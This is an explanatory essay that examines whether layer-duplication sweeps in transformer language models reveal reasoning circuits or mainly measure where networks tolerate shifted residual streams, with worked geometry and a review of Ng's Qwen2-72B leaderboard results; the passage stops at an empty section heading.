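# Why repeating transformer layers may measure distribution shift rather than mechanism

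## What a layer-duplication sweep does, and two ways to read it

Layer duplication modifies a trained language model by running some of its layers twice, without further training or changes to its weights. A duplication sweep does this for every possible block of consecutive layers, one block at a time, and records how each modified model scores on a test. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) plots the results as heatmaps and compares them to functional MRI scans of a brain. On that comparison, the bright regions are where the model does its thinking. Another reading is that the heatmap may mostly show which parts of the network can tolerate unfamiliar input, because a layer that runs a second time receives a kind of input it did not receive in training.

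### Inside a transformer

Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, and passes this vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector passing through the layers the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

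A layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens. The feed-forward sublayer then processes each token's stream separately. Both add their output to the stream instead of replacing it, so a layer's output stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Most current models use a design called pre-norm, in which each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream but writes to the unnormalised stream. If h(l) is the stream as it enters layer l, then in the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, lightly simplified, one layer computes:

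```
u      = h(l) + Attention(Norm(h(l)))
h(l+1) = u + FeedForward(Norm(u))
```

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size, so a sublayer responds to the direction of the stream and hardly at all to its length. The stream itself isn't rescaled, and its length tends to grow with depth as sublayers add their outputs to it.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out that the logits are in effect a linear projection of the summed outputs of all the components. So a layer's addition can influence the answer in two ways, because later layers may take it as input and it is also part of the final sum. Both matter when a block of layers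 is repeated, since the block then adds to the stream twice.

### Configurations and the sweep

Number the layers of an N-layer model from 0 to N−1. In configuration (i, j), layers i to j−1 run twice and all the others run once. Ng's example is (2, 7) in a model with nine layers:

```
before the block:        layers 0, 1
block, first pass:       layers 2, 3, 4, 5, 6
block, second pass:      layers 2, 3, 4, 5, 6
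after the block:         layers 7, 8
```

The second number is the index of the first layer after the block, so j−i layers run twice, or five in this example. *CircuitProbe* (2026), which tries to predict good blocks without a full sweep, uses the same convention. *Inference-Path Optimization via Circuit Duplication in Frozen Visual Transformers* (2026), which applies the method to image models, instead counts layer j as part of the block, so its (2, 6) is (2, 7) in the notation used here.

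In an 80-layer model, a block that starts at layer 0 can have any of 80 lengths, a block that starts at layer 1 any of 79, and so on down to a single option for the last layer. That gives 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 configurations, or 3,241 with the unmodified model. *CircuitProbe* reduces the search by trying only blocks of three to five layers, which leaves about 110 candidates in a 40-layer model.

None of these variants needs new parameters, and software can point to the same stored weights twice, but repeating layers does add computation. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) gives the increase: repeating m of N layers multiplies the computation per token by about (N+m)/N. For (2, 7) in a nine-layer model, which repeats five layers, the factor is 14/9, or about 1.56.

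For each configuration, the experimenter tests the modified model and subtracts the original model's score on the same questions to get the delta. Long benchmarks are impractical over thousands of runs, so Ng chose short questions with answers that a program can mark. The deltas go into a grid with i on one axis and j on the other. Single-layer repeats lie along the diagonal, longer blocks lie further from it, and the corner farthest from the diagonal is the model that runs its entire stack twice. Ng colours improvements red and declines blue.

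### Where the inputs become unfamiliar

The path for (2, 7) adds a connection from the output of layer 6 back into layer 2, called the re-entry point. The exit point is where the second pass ends and its output enters layer 7. Layer 7 also follows layer 6 in the original model, but here it receives a different stream.

Write F for the total that layers 2 to 6 add to a stream in one pass. In the original model, layer 7 receives

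```
h(7) = h(2) + F(h(2))
```

and in the modified model it receives

```
h(2) + F(h(2)) + F(h(7))
```

At the re-entry point, layer 2 receives h(7) in place of h(2). The original model produces the same h(7) for the same text, but in training that vector went only to layer 7. In training, layer 2 received streams that did not yet contain the additions of layers 2 to 6, and now it receives one that does. Layers 3 to 6 have the same problem on their second run. The problem at the exit point is different, because layer 7 receives a vector that the original model would not have produced at that depth for that text. This changes the inputs to layer 8, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix as well. Only the first pass through layers 0 to 6 runs on familiar input.

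Blocks at the start or end of the model are special cases. When i = 0, the second pass gives the first layer a residual stream that the block has already processed, instead of the bare embeddings it normally receives. When j = N, no later layer can compensate for the change, because the output of the second pass goes directly to the final normalisation and unembedding.

A distribution shift occurs when the hidden states a layer receives differ from those it received in training. Ng acknowledges that training fits each layer to the statistics of the previous layer's output, and that no layer received a later layer's output during training. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that plain repetition changes the scale of the hidden state as well as the effective depth, and so pushes activations out of the region they normally occupy. *Training-Free Looped Transformers*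 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses numerical integration to describe the mismatch at the block's exit. It treats one pass through a block as a step that carries the hidden state from time 0 to time 1. A second full pass carries it to time 2, but the layers after the block were trained on the hidden state at time 1.

### Two readings of the same map

On the mechanism reading, a sweep shows which layers compute the answer. On this view, the layers in a block with a positive delta together carry out an operation that the task needs, and the second pass applies that operation again to its own earlier result, taking it further. If the delta collapses when the block grows or shrinks by a layer, the operation has a boundary. Ng holds a strong form of this view. He describes the middle of a large model as a set of circuits, meaning multi-layer units that each perform one complete operation and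 only work whole, and he thinks the sweep finds their edges. *CircuitProbe* likewise describes locating "reasoning circuits". Much of the other work on looping trained models relies on the weaker assumption that a repeated block adds useful depth, which Sukthanker and Cameron identify as implicit.

On the tolerance reading, a sweep shows where the network withstands shifted hidden states. A block does well on the map if layer i can still process h(j) sensibly and the layers from j onward can still use the output. Chen and colleagues suggest that such places might exist because some layers are redundant. Other researchers had found middle layers that can be deleted with little loss in performance, and Chen and colleagues argue that the redundancy that makes a layer safe to delete also makes it safe to apply again. If they are right, a layer that is safe to repeat need not be where the reasoning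 happens, and if anything is less likely to be.

Tolerance can explain why a score fails to fall but not why it rises, so tolerance alone would be a hard explanation to believe for a large, reliable gain. But the tolerance reading is about the shape of the map, and it can allow for gains in several ways. Extra computation might help a little almost anywhere, so that the gain is visible only where the harm is small. Some of the red cells in a grid of 3,240 will be red by chance. A disturbance that adds no useful computation might also happen to raise a score, for instance by disrupting an error the model usually makes.

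The two readings predict different results for a matched perturbation, a change to the hidden state that matches the second pass's change in size or statistics but involves none of its computation. Under the mechanism reading, a matched perturbation should not reproduce the gains, and the places where it does the least harm need not match the red region. Under the tolerance reading, a map of the harm from matched perturbations should look much like the sweep.

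### One number, two unknowns

The difficulty fits in one line:

```
delta(i, j) = benefit(i, j) − damage(i, j)
```

Benefit and damage can be defined exactly using an ideal version of configuration (i, j), which performs all the computation of the second pass but in which every layer can use its input as well as it uses ordinary input. Benefit is the ideal model's score minus the original model's score. Damage is the ideal model's score minus the real modified model's score. When damage is subtracted from benefit, the ideal score cancels and leaves the delta, so the formula is true by definition. It is not much help by itself, because nobody can run the ideal model and a sweep measures only the difference between benefit and damage.

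Some invented numbers show how much this hides.

| What the second pass does | Benefit | Damage | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds almost nothing to the stream | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful work, but a harmful shift | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A little useful work, small shift | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| A lot of useful work, severe shift | 12 | 15 | −3 |

Idle and busy blocks can both have a delta of zero. A negative delta doesn't mean a block is idle either, because a block that added nothing on its second pass would leave the score unchanged. In the table, the block with the largest benefit has the worst delta.

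The same doubt applies to positive deltas. Suppose repeating any block gave a benefit of 3 points, but did 1 point of damage in the middle of the stack and 8 points near the ends. The heatmap would show a warm region in the middle (+2) and cold edges (−5). It would look like a map of where the model reasons, even though the benefit is the same for every block and all the variation comes from damage.

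Even measuring directly how much a second run of each layer helps would not quite settle which layers compute the answer, because a layer can do essential work that only needs doing once. For example, the model might fail without a layer that joins the pieces of a split word into a single meaning, but running that layer again would add nothing.

Researchers have already met a version of this problem in ablation, where they disable a component to measure how much the model's performance drops. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) splits this drop into two effects: deletion, where the model loses information that the component carried, and spoofing, where the replacement value misleads later layers or puts them in a state that training never prepared them for. Only deletion reflects the component's importance, so the paper minimizes spoofing by replacing the component's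 output with whichever constant hurts performance least. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raises the same concern about removing parts of a model's input. Without retraining, accuracy could fall because information was lost or just because the altered input is unlike the training data.

A small score change is harder to interpret for duplication than for ablation. In ablation, deletion and spoofing usually both lower the score, so a small drop at least suggests that both effects are small. Duplication can produce a benefit that raises the score and damage that lowers it, so a small change may mean that two large effects mostly cancelled.

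### How both can be partly true

Both readings can be true. A delta is positive only where the benefit of repeating a block exceeds the damage, so the model must tolerate the repetition to some degree before any benefit is visible. Even if a block contained exactly the computation a problem needs, a second pass wouldn't help if later layers couldn't use the result.

Ng, the main advocate of circuits, accepts part of this. In a 2026 follow-up post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, he explains that looping back works when a layer's input and output distributions are similar enough to avoid a catastrophic mismatch, which is the tolerance condition. He takes the similarity as a sign that these layers reason in a format-independent internal language, and regards the heatmaps as confirmation. But the similarity alone would predict a warm region in the middle of the stack, whether or not that region holds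 any circuits. *Inference-Path Optimization via Circuit Duplication in Frozen Visual Transformers* is more cautious. It suggests that residual connections let a network keep working after re-entry, but calls this speculative.

If both play a part, tolerance probably sets the broad outline of the map and benefit explains some of the variation inside it. Sharp edges don't easily separate the two, because moving j by one layer changes what the block computes, which state goes back into layer i, and which layer receives the result. A sudden drop could mean that the block now includes only part of a neighbouring operation, or that a layer is receiving a state it handles poorly.

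The difference between the two readings matters to anyone who uses a sweep to locate a capability. A researcher who trusts the mechanism reading might look for arithmetic circuitry in the red region, or prune blue layers in the belief that arithmetic does not depend on them. If the map mainly shows where duplication does damage, the researcher may be searching in the wrong place or pruning layers the model needs. Similarly, two models whose maps peak at different depths may reason at different depths, or they may do the same work at the same depths and differ only in where they can tolerate a shifted residual stream. Someone who only wants a higher score can ignore most of this, since the delta measures the change in score, at least on the test they used.

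## How a second pass changes the hidden state that later layers receive

A second pass adds a term to the residual stream that later layers receive. In the example configuration (2, 7), this term is F(h(7)). It changes both the length of the stream and the proportions in which the stream mixes the contributions of earlier layers. Pre-norm largely compensates for the change in length but does not correct the change in proportions, so most of the damage from repeating a block probably comes from the change in proportions.

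### Why the stream gets longer

When a layer or block adds an update f to a stream h, the squared length (or squared norm) of the result is

```
‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·f + ‖f‖²
```

The last term, ‖f‖², is never negative. The middle term, 2h·f, is zero if the update is perpendicular to the stream, positive if it points partly along the stream, and negative if it points partly against it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so a layer that writes something unrelated to the existing contents makes the stream longer. To keep the length constant, the layer would have to write partly against the stream, with h·f equal to −‖f‖²/2.

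How fast the residual stream grows depends on the length and direction of each layer's update. If the updates all have the same length and are perpendicular to the stream, the stream's squared length rises by a fixed amount per layer, so its length grows with the square root of depth. If the updates also have a fixed positive component along the stream, its length eventually grows in proportion to depth. If each update's length is a fixed fraction of the stream's current length, the stream grows exponentially with depth.

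Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, derive bounds on how fast the variance of the residual stream grows with depth in pre-norm transformers. They assume that hidden states and weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so the variance is the stream's squared length divided by the number of dimensions. It grows at least linearly and at most exponentially. In the abstract they call the growth exponential, but that is only the upper bound. They also measured rising variance in a model with 130 million parameters. An earlier theoretical paper, *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), had derived linear growth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that variance at the last layer rises with the number of layers when width stays fixed.

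Larger models show the same growth, though not at a steady rate. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) reports that in Phi-2, a 32-layer model from Microsoft, the mean length rises from 25.9 at the input of layer 2 to 131.9 at the input of layer 28. *GEMS* (Deng, 2026) reports that on one prompt the length of Qwen3.5-4B's stream grows from 2.09 after the first layer to 84.65 after the last. Most of that growth comes after layer 14. The length is 10.50 after both layer 10 and layer 14, so the layers in between either add very little or add vectors that partly oppose the stream.

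As the stream grows, later layers also become less sensitive to disturbances, because normalisation divides by the stream's length and so shrinks the effect of a given disturbance on a sublayer's input. Sun and colleagues argue that deep layers in pre-norm models consequently pass their input through almost unchanged, which they call the curse of depth. If they are right, repeating a late layer should neither help nor hurt much, whatever the layer computes. The very last layer can be an exception. In Deng's measurements it raises the stream's length from 61.26 to 84.65, so its update must be at least 23.39 long, over a third of the length of the stream it receives.

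It is less clear that growth makes deep layers weak. Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling as a remedy, which divides each normalised input by the square root of the layer's index, and report better training and more useful deep layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth* (2025) tested it and found no discernible improvement in how much the models used their depth.

### A worked example

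Suppose the stream has length 10 when it enters a block, and the block adds a perpendicular update of length 4. The new length is √(100 + 16), or about 10.77. If the second pass adds exactly the same update again, the stream contains 8 units in the update's direction, and its length is √(100 + 64), or about 12.81.

The next sublayer reads the normalised copy, here rescaled to length 1:

| | Original model | After a second pass | Change |
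|---|---|---|---|
| Length before normalisation | 10.77 | 12.81 | +19% |
| Old feature after normalisation | 0.928 | 0.781 | −16% |
| Block's own feature after normalisation | 0.371 | 0.625 | +68% |

The "old feature" is whatever the stream held before the block. The second pass does not erase it, but normalisation restores the stream's length without restoring its proportions. A later layer that depends on the old feature therefore receives 16% less of it, while a layer that responds to the block's own feature receives 68% more.

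All this assumes that both passes add the same update. They rarely will, since the block reads a different stream the second time. The outcome depends a good deal on what the second pass adds:

| Second pass adds | Length | Old feature | Block's own feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same update | 12.81 | −16% | +68% |
| Half the same update | 11.66 | −8% | +39% |
| A new update of length 4, perpendicular to both | 11.49 | −6% | −6% |
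| The exact opposite of the first update | 10.00 | +8% | −100% |

On the second pass, a block might add only half as much if it tops up a feature that the stream already partly contains. It might add the opposite if it normally removes something and overshoots the second time. If the second pass carried out a further step of reasoning and stored a new intermediate result, we would expect its update to be perpendicular to the first. But a perpendicular update could equally be noise, since its direction alone doesn't show whether the new content is useful.

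The first row weakens the case for the mechanism reading. If the second update were identical to the first, running the block once and doubling its update would produce the same exit state. The second pass would amplify the first result without computing anything new, so it would not be a second round of reasoning. It could still help, for example if the model normally gives that result too little weight.

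### A formula for similarity between layers

Carlo Nicolini gives a general version of this geometry in a blog post, *The hidden graphs behind residual connections*. Let r be the length of the block's update divided by the length of the stream entering the block, and let φ be the angle between them. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after the block is

```
C = (1 + r cos φ) / sqrt(1 + 2r cos φ + r²)
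```

The numerator comes from the dot product of h with h + f, and the denominator comes from the length of h + f. Dividing both by the length of h leaves only r and φ. In the worked example, r is 0.4 and φ is a right angle, so C is 1/√1.16, or 0.928. This equals the share of the old feature because the old feature is the original direction of the stream.

For small updates the formula simplifies to

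```
1 − C ≈ ½ r² sin² φ
```

Nicolini argues that duplication roughly doubles r and leaves φ unchanged. Since the gap between C and 1 depends on the square of r, the gap should roughly quadruple.

The factor of four holds only in the limit of small updates. In the worked example, the gap goes from 0.072 to 0.219, a factor of about 3.1. For perpendicular updates, the factor is 3.9 with r = 0.1 and 1.9 with r = 1. It falls as r grows because cosine similarity levels off. Once the update is much larger than the stream, doubling it hardly changes the direction. The claim that both passes add nearly the same update is also a small-update approximation. Nicolini derives it by treating the block as approximately linear around its first pass, with an error that grows in proportion to r.

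He presents the account as a hypothesis and proposes ways to test it. In a successful block, he expects the second update to have about the same length and direction as the first. He also expects the state that returns to layer i to resemble that layer's ordinary input (the tolerance condition). If the first prediction holds, it would suggest that good blocks gain mostly from amplification. That would be hard to reconcile with his description of duplication as giving a "reasoning cortex" more room to think.

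Two of Nicolini's other conclusions do not follow from the formula. The first is that similarities between layers outside the block stay the same. Those layers keep their weights, but layer j and every layer after it receive a different stream, so their similarities can change. The second is his explanation for Ng's report that repeating a single middle layer usually lowers scores. Nicolini says only a block holds a multi-step circuit worth doubling, but this assumes the mechanism reading rather than deriving it. By the formula, a single layer should be safer to repeat, because it usually adds less than a block and so should displace the stream less. Defenders of the tolerance reading still have to explain why repeating a single layer usually lowers scores if displacement is all that matters.

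### What a longer stream does by itself

Because Norm discards length, Norm(c·h) = Norm(h) for any positive number c, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. So if an experimenter stretches the stream by a factor c just before layer j, the attention sublayer in that layer computes exactly what it would have computed anyway. The only difference is that its output joins a longer stream:

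```
c·h + Attention(Norm(c·h)) = c · ( h + (1/c) · Attention(Norm(h)) )
```

The same step applies to every later sublayer, and the final normalisation removes the remaining factor c before the model computes its logits. Stretching the stream by c at the exit point therefore has the same effect on the logits as keeping its length and dividing everything that later sublayers write by c. In the worked example c is 1.19, so the later layers' contributions shrink by 16% relative to what came before them. That may matter, but it is a much simpler disturbance than a change in proportions. A norm-matching test, which resets the length after the second pass, would undo only the stretch.

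Results from other models also suggest that direction matters more than length. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examined eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and concluded that behaviour depends on the direction of the residual stream, not its length. The argument relies partly on the claim that normalisation constrains the stream's length at every layer. This is false for pre-norm models, but the conclusion can still hold because their sublayers read only a normalised copy of the stream.

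### Is length a depth signal?

*LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) argues that growth in the residual stream's norm reflects an encoding of depth, similar to the positional encodings transformers use for tokens. If layers used this norm as a depth signal, a second pass would give layer i a misleading signal.

Srivastava and Kanan's evidence concerns the learned weights in Norm, which the examples so far have left out. After rescaling the stream, Norm multiplies each coordinate by one of these weights, and every layer has its own set. In 16 trained language models from nine families, they found that the weights tend to grow with depth and that their direction rotates gradually, tracing an arc of about 143 degrees from the first layer to the last in Llama 2 7B. About 99% of the coordinates follow a single shared trajectory, and the rotation comes from the few that don't.

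So the depth code is in the model's weights. The paper does not show that a layer computes its depth from the length of the stream, and scale invariance makes this almost impossible. When layer i runs a second time, its weights and the rescaled length of its input are the same as before, but the mixture of features in that input is different. The weights suit the proportions of features in h(i), and they now receive those in h(j).

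The paper's training experiments provide better evidence about whether a long stream is harmful. Srivastava and Kanan replaced each layer's separate weights with a shared set, scaled and rotated according to depth, and applied it to each sublayer's input and output. At 1.3 billion parameters, the modified model had four times the variance of an ordinary pre-norm model at the end of the stack, yet it reached the same loss with an estimated 3.4 times less training compute.

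They also tried the method on Parcae, a looped language model that applies the same block repeatedly during training. At 770 million parameters, the length of the looped state grew to about a billion, compared with about a thousand in the original Parcae, but validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 12.49 to 12.09. Each layer in the loop kept the same depth index on every pass, as a duplicated layer does. This result makes length alone a poor explanation for the damage, but it does not show that an untrained loop is safe, because these models learned to work with very long states.

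### The direction that keeps feed-forward units quiet

A change in proportions could do damage through the feed-forward sublayer. Each of its thousands of hidden units computes a weighted sum of the normalised stream and becomes active when the sum is high enough. Most units are inactive most of the time. In a sample of units from Phi-2, Tuomi found that the median unit was active at 7.6% of token positions.

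The stream itself is mostly what keeps the units off. The average of the normalised stream at a given layer, taken over a lot of ordinary text, is not zero because the streams share a direction. Tuomi calls this the reference. In the middle layers of Phi-2, almost every unit has weights that turn the reference into a negative contribution, which acts as a threshold that other features must overcome. This contribution is 48 to 56 times as large as the unit's explicit bias, the constant that sets the threshold in textbook descriptions.

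Tuomi tested this by changing the amount of the reference in the stream at one layer. To measure the effect on the next-token distribution, he used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. These are the results at layer 10:

| Change to the stream at layer 10 | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| Reference removed | 0.519 |
| Reference halved | 0.040 |
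| Reference doubled | 0.060 |
| Same amount removed along a random direction | 0.022 |

Removing the reference made strong activations about nine times as common. A random change of equal size had very little effect, so the size of a disturbance is a poor predictor of its effect unless its direction is also known.

A second pass can strengthen or dilute the reference. Through layer 27 of Phi-2, the average output of every sublayer points at least slightly in the reference's direction, so a repeated block would probably add more of it. But if the block adds proportionally more of everything else, the reference is diluted and too many units switch on. In the worked example, the old feature lost 16%. If the reference belonged entirely to that feature, it would also lose 16%, much less than the halving in the table, so the dilution should do only modest harm at any single layer.

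At the re-entry point in configuration (10, 18), layer 10 would receive a stream whose average direction is the one normally found at the input of layer 18. Tuomi also tested nearly this substitution in isolation, replacing only layer 10's average direction with layer 18's. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.94, and the KL divergence was only 0.004. Layers further apart are less compatible. The average directions at layers 6 and 22 have a similarity of 0.81, and those at layers 6 and 30 only 0.24.

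This favours the tolerance reading. For this one component of the stream, re-entry in Phi-2 should be nearly harmless for a moderate block in the middle and much worse for a block that spans most of the stack. A map drawn from these numbers would show little harm in the middle and much more in the far corner, without anyone testing the model on a single question. The map would be incomplete, because the substitution left the other features untouched. Tuomi notes that the way the reference changes across layers is specific to Phi-2, although four other model families show the same basic coupling between the reference and the feed-forward units.

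The reference makes it harder to predict which blocks are good to repeat from the similarity between layers. Nicolini recommends subtracting each layer's average before comparing streams, because the shared component can dominate the raw cosine. Subtracting it makes differences between texts easier to see, but also removes the component that sets the thresholds in Phi-2. Two layers could therefore look compatible after centring and still have different references. This possibility matters when interpreting Ng's own cosine scans.

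### Shifted keys and values

Attention spreads the shift from one token to another. For every token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the normalised stream. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and softmax turns the results into weights. The head outputs the sum of those tokens' values, multiplied by their weights.

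When a block runs again, it computes new queries, keys and values from streams it has already changed. Attention scores can change sharply because each is a dot product of a query and a key, and both have shifted. In the worked example, if every token's stream has changed in the same proportions, a score that depends on the block's own feature in both the query and the key is multiplied by 1.68², or about 2.8, while one that depends only on old features is multiplied by 0.84², or about 0.7.

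Softmax then amplifies the change. Suppose two earlier tokens have scores of 2 and 1, both based on the block's own feature. Softmax gives them weights of 73% and 27%. Multiplying both scores by 2.83 changes the weights to 94% and 6%, so a head that was blending information from both tokens now copies almost entirely from one. Some models normalise queries and keys separately, which would weaken this effect. The values have also shifted, so even a head that attends to the right token may retrieve an unfamiliar mixture of features.

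The same thing happens after the exit point, where layer j and the layers after it build their keys and values from shifted streams. A token whose own stream barely changed can still receive a different update because the streams of earlier tokens changed.

Tuomi observed this kind of spread in Phi-2. He removed the reference from eight consecutive token positions at layer 6 and measured the effect only at later, unedited positions. Attention is the only route between positions in a transformer, so the effect had to travel through keys and values. Thirty-two tokens after the edited window, the KL divergence was still 0.098, which was 16% of its size inside the window and 54 times the effect of an equally large random edit. Generated text typically diverged from the original within two tokens. But the edit did not consistently make the correct next token less likely, and on some tokens it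 helped. A disturbance can thus occasionally raise a score without contributing any useful computation.

### How much of the shift fades

A shift at the exit point may not stay large. Later layers keep adding to the residual stream, so the extra update makes up a shrinking fraction of the total even if no layer corrects it. Later layers might also respond to the shift by partly cancelling or amplifying it.

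The steering experiment in Deng's paper shows how the length can recover. Steering means adding vectors to the hidden states of a running model to change its behaviour. Deng added three such vectors, meant to express empathy, accountability and minimalism, at every layer from 9 to 20 of Qwen3.5-4B, and recorded the length of the stream with and without them:

| After layer | Unsteered length | Steered length | Ratio | Difference |
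|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.38 | 8.38 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 10.46 | 17.61 | 1.68 | 7.15 |
| 18 | 13.38 | 45.53 | 3.40 | 32.15 |
| 20 | 20.01 | 67.90 | 3.39 | 47.89 |
| 24 | 35.30 | 73.19 | 2.07 | 37.89 |
| 28 | 52.33 | 82.31 | 1.57 | 29.98 |
| 30 | 61.26 | 97.36 | 1.59 | 36.10 |
| 31 | 84.65 | 91.92 | 1.09 | 7.27 |

At its peak, the steered stream was 3.40 times as long as the unsteered stream, but by the last layer it was only 1.09 times as long. Most of this drop came from growth of the unsteered stream. If the difference in length had stayed at 47.89, the ratio would still have fallen to about 1.57. The rest of the drop came mostly from the last layer, where the steered stream got shorter while the unsteered one grew by more than a third.

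A final state of nearly normal length can still have the wrong contents. In this test, the probability of the model's most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%, and the next-token distribution became much more spread out. The test used a single prompt and a much harsher intervention than the 19% increase in the worked example, so it does not show how much damage to expect from one repeated block.

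A gentler experiment in the same paper shows that changes in direction can persist. Deng injected the vectors while preserving the length of the attention output, then measured how far the stream remained turned towards each vector after the injections stopped. Between layers 22 and 30, the average turn shrank by only 20% to 30%. When Deng instead changed the full output of each layer, again keeping its length constant, accuracy on 50 maths problems fell from 92% to 4%. At the stated strengths, the change turned the stream by at most about 9 degrees per layer, but it was applied at twelve successive layers.

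If the shift from a repeated block fades in a similar way, its effect depends on where the block ends. In Qwen3.5-4B the stream grows about eightfold between layer 14 and the end of the model. If later layers neither amplified nor cancelled it, an extra update added after layer 14 would finish with about an eighth of its original relative weight, while one added after layer 30 would keep nearly three-quarters. But the earlier update passes through many more layers, each of which can react to it. Dilution favours blocks that end early, while accumulated reactions favour blocks that end late, and the balance could produce a warm region somewhere in the middle even if every block did equally useful work.

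## The Qwen2-72B and Qwen3.5-27B sweeps and the claim of reasoning circuits

Most of the evidence for reasoning circuits comes from three blog posts that Ng published in March 2026. The first reports experiments from late 2023 to mid-2024 on Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer model from Alibaba. The second repeats the sweep on the newer, 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. The third tries to explain the results by comparing how models represent the same sentence in different languages. The gains from repeating layers look real, but the case for circuits weakens with each post.

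### Goliath-120b

Ng's work started from Goliath-120b, which a user named Alpindale released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November 2023. The model alternates between layers of two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B. It runs layers 0 to 15 of the first, then layers 8 to 23 of the second, then layers 17 to 31 of the first, and so on up to layer 79. Each switch sends the stream back seven or eight layers, so the model has 137 layers and eight re-entry points.

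Ng thought its performance was decent but no breakthrough. He was astonished that it worked at all, and concluded that layers are far more interchangeable than anyone had reason to expect. He had also noticed that language models could answer questions written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into random-looking characters. From these two observations, he guessed that early layers translate any input into an internal language, middle layers reason in that language, and late layers translate back. If so, repeating some of the middle layers might improve a model's reasoning.

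Goliath is evidence more about what models tolerate than about circuits. Its switches come every 15 or 16 layers, so they are unlikely to follow the edges of functional units, and nearly every layer from 8 to 71 runs once in each of the two models. If a model consisted of circuits that only work whole, some of these eight loops should have cut through one. They may have done so with modest damage, which the informal impression that the model was "decent" could have missed. Either way, models were already known to survive a jump back of seven layers, the size of Ng's best loop in Qwen2-72B, at many depths.

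### The two tests behind the maps

Ng used two short tests because the sweep covered 3,240 configurations. One had 16 arithmetic questions, such as finding the cube root of 74,088,893,247, which the model had to answer without writing out any steps. The other had 16 items from EQ-Bench, in which the model reads about a social situation and rates from 0 to 100 how strongly a character feels certain emotions.

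He deliberately picked two unrelated tasks, reasoning that a configuration that improves both must be improving something structural. This is a sensible way to look for a better model, but it makes the winning block harder to interpret. If arithmetic and empathy had separate circuits, their best blocks should usually lie in different places. The tolerance reading predicts a block that helps with both, because the places where the network tolerates a second pass should be much the same for any task.

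The arithmetic scoring matters too. Ng had noticed that models often get a number almost right and then leave off the last digit, or add a stray character that stops his program from reading the answer. He therefore gave partial credit based on how close the answer is to the correct number, with a penalty for missing digits. The cube root above is about 4,200. Under his formula:

| Answer | Score |
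|---|---|
| 4200 | 1.00 |
| 4000 | 0.95 |
| 420 | 0.75 |
| Unreadable | 0 |

A rough guess with the right number of digits loses 5%, while an answer that has every important digit but stops one digit short loses 25%. A second pass could therefore raise the arithmetic score by making the model finish its numbers, even if its arithmetic doesn't improve. There are 16 questions, so turning one unreadable answer into a nearly correct one raises the average by about 0.06.

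### What (45, 52) gained on the leaderboard

The best configuration for Qwen2-72B was (45, 52), which runs layers 45 to 51 twice. Ng applied it to calme-2.1-qwen2-72b, a fine-tuned version of the model, and submitted the resulting model to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where it took first place. His model card, *RYS XLarge*, lists improvements as percentages, including 17.72% on one benchmark.

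These are relative changes, not percentage points. The original model's scores are on its model card, *calme 2.1 qwen2 72b*, and the automated account leaderboard-pr-bot posted the modified model's scores in *Adding Evaluation Results*. Subtracting the original scores from the modified model's gives the change in points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | Modified | Points | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
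| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 | −2.05% |
| BBH | Mixed hard reasoning tasks | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 | +2.51% |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Competition mathematics | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 | +8.16% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 | +2.58% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 | +17.72% |
| MMLU-PRO | Broad knowledge | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 | +0.31% |
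| Average | | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 | +2.61% |

The average rose by 1.14 points, nearly all of it from MATH and MuSR. The 17.72% gain on MuSR looks large mainly because the original score was low. Ng announced the work on the forum Hacker News under his username, dnhkng (2026). The announcement, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, claimed an improvement on every leaderboard benchmark, but his own post acknowledges that IFEval is an exception.

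Still, this is the best evidence in the three posts that duplication can help. Ng chose the block using only arithmetic and EQ-Bench, so he did not tune it to the leaderboard. The gains appeared on tests quite unlike the ones he used, and there would be no reason to expect them if the model merely tolerated repeated layers.

However, the leaderboard result is weak evidence about where the benefit comes from, because it only compares one duplicated block with no duplication. Without leaderboard scores for blocks elsewhere in the stack, or for a matched perturbation, it is unclear whether layers 45 to 51 are special or many repeats of similar size would have done as well. The lower IFEval score is consistent with both explanations, since extra reasoning may not help a model follow formatting instructions, and a shifted residual stream may make its output slightly less controlled.

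### From heatmaps to circuits

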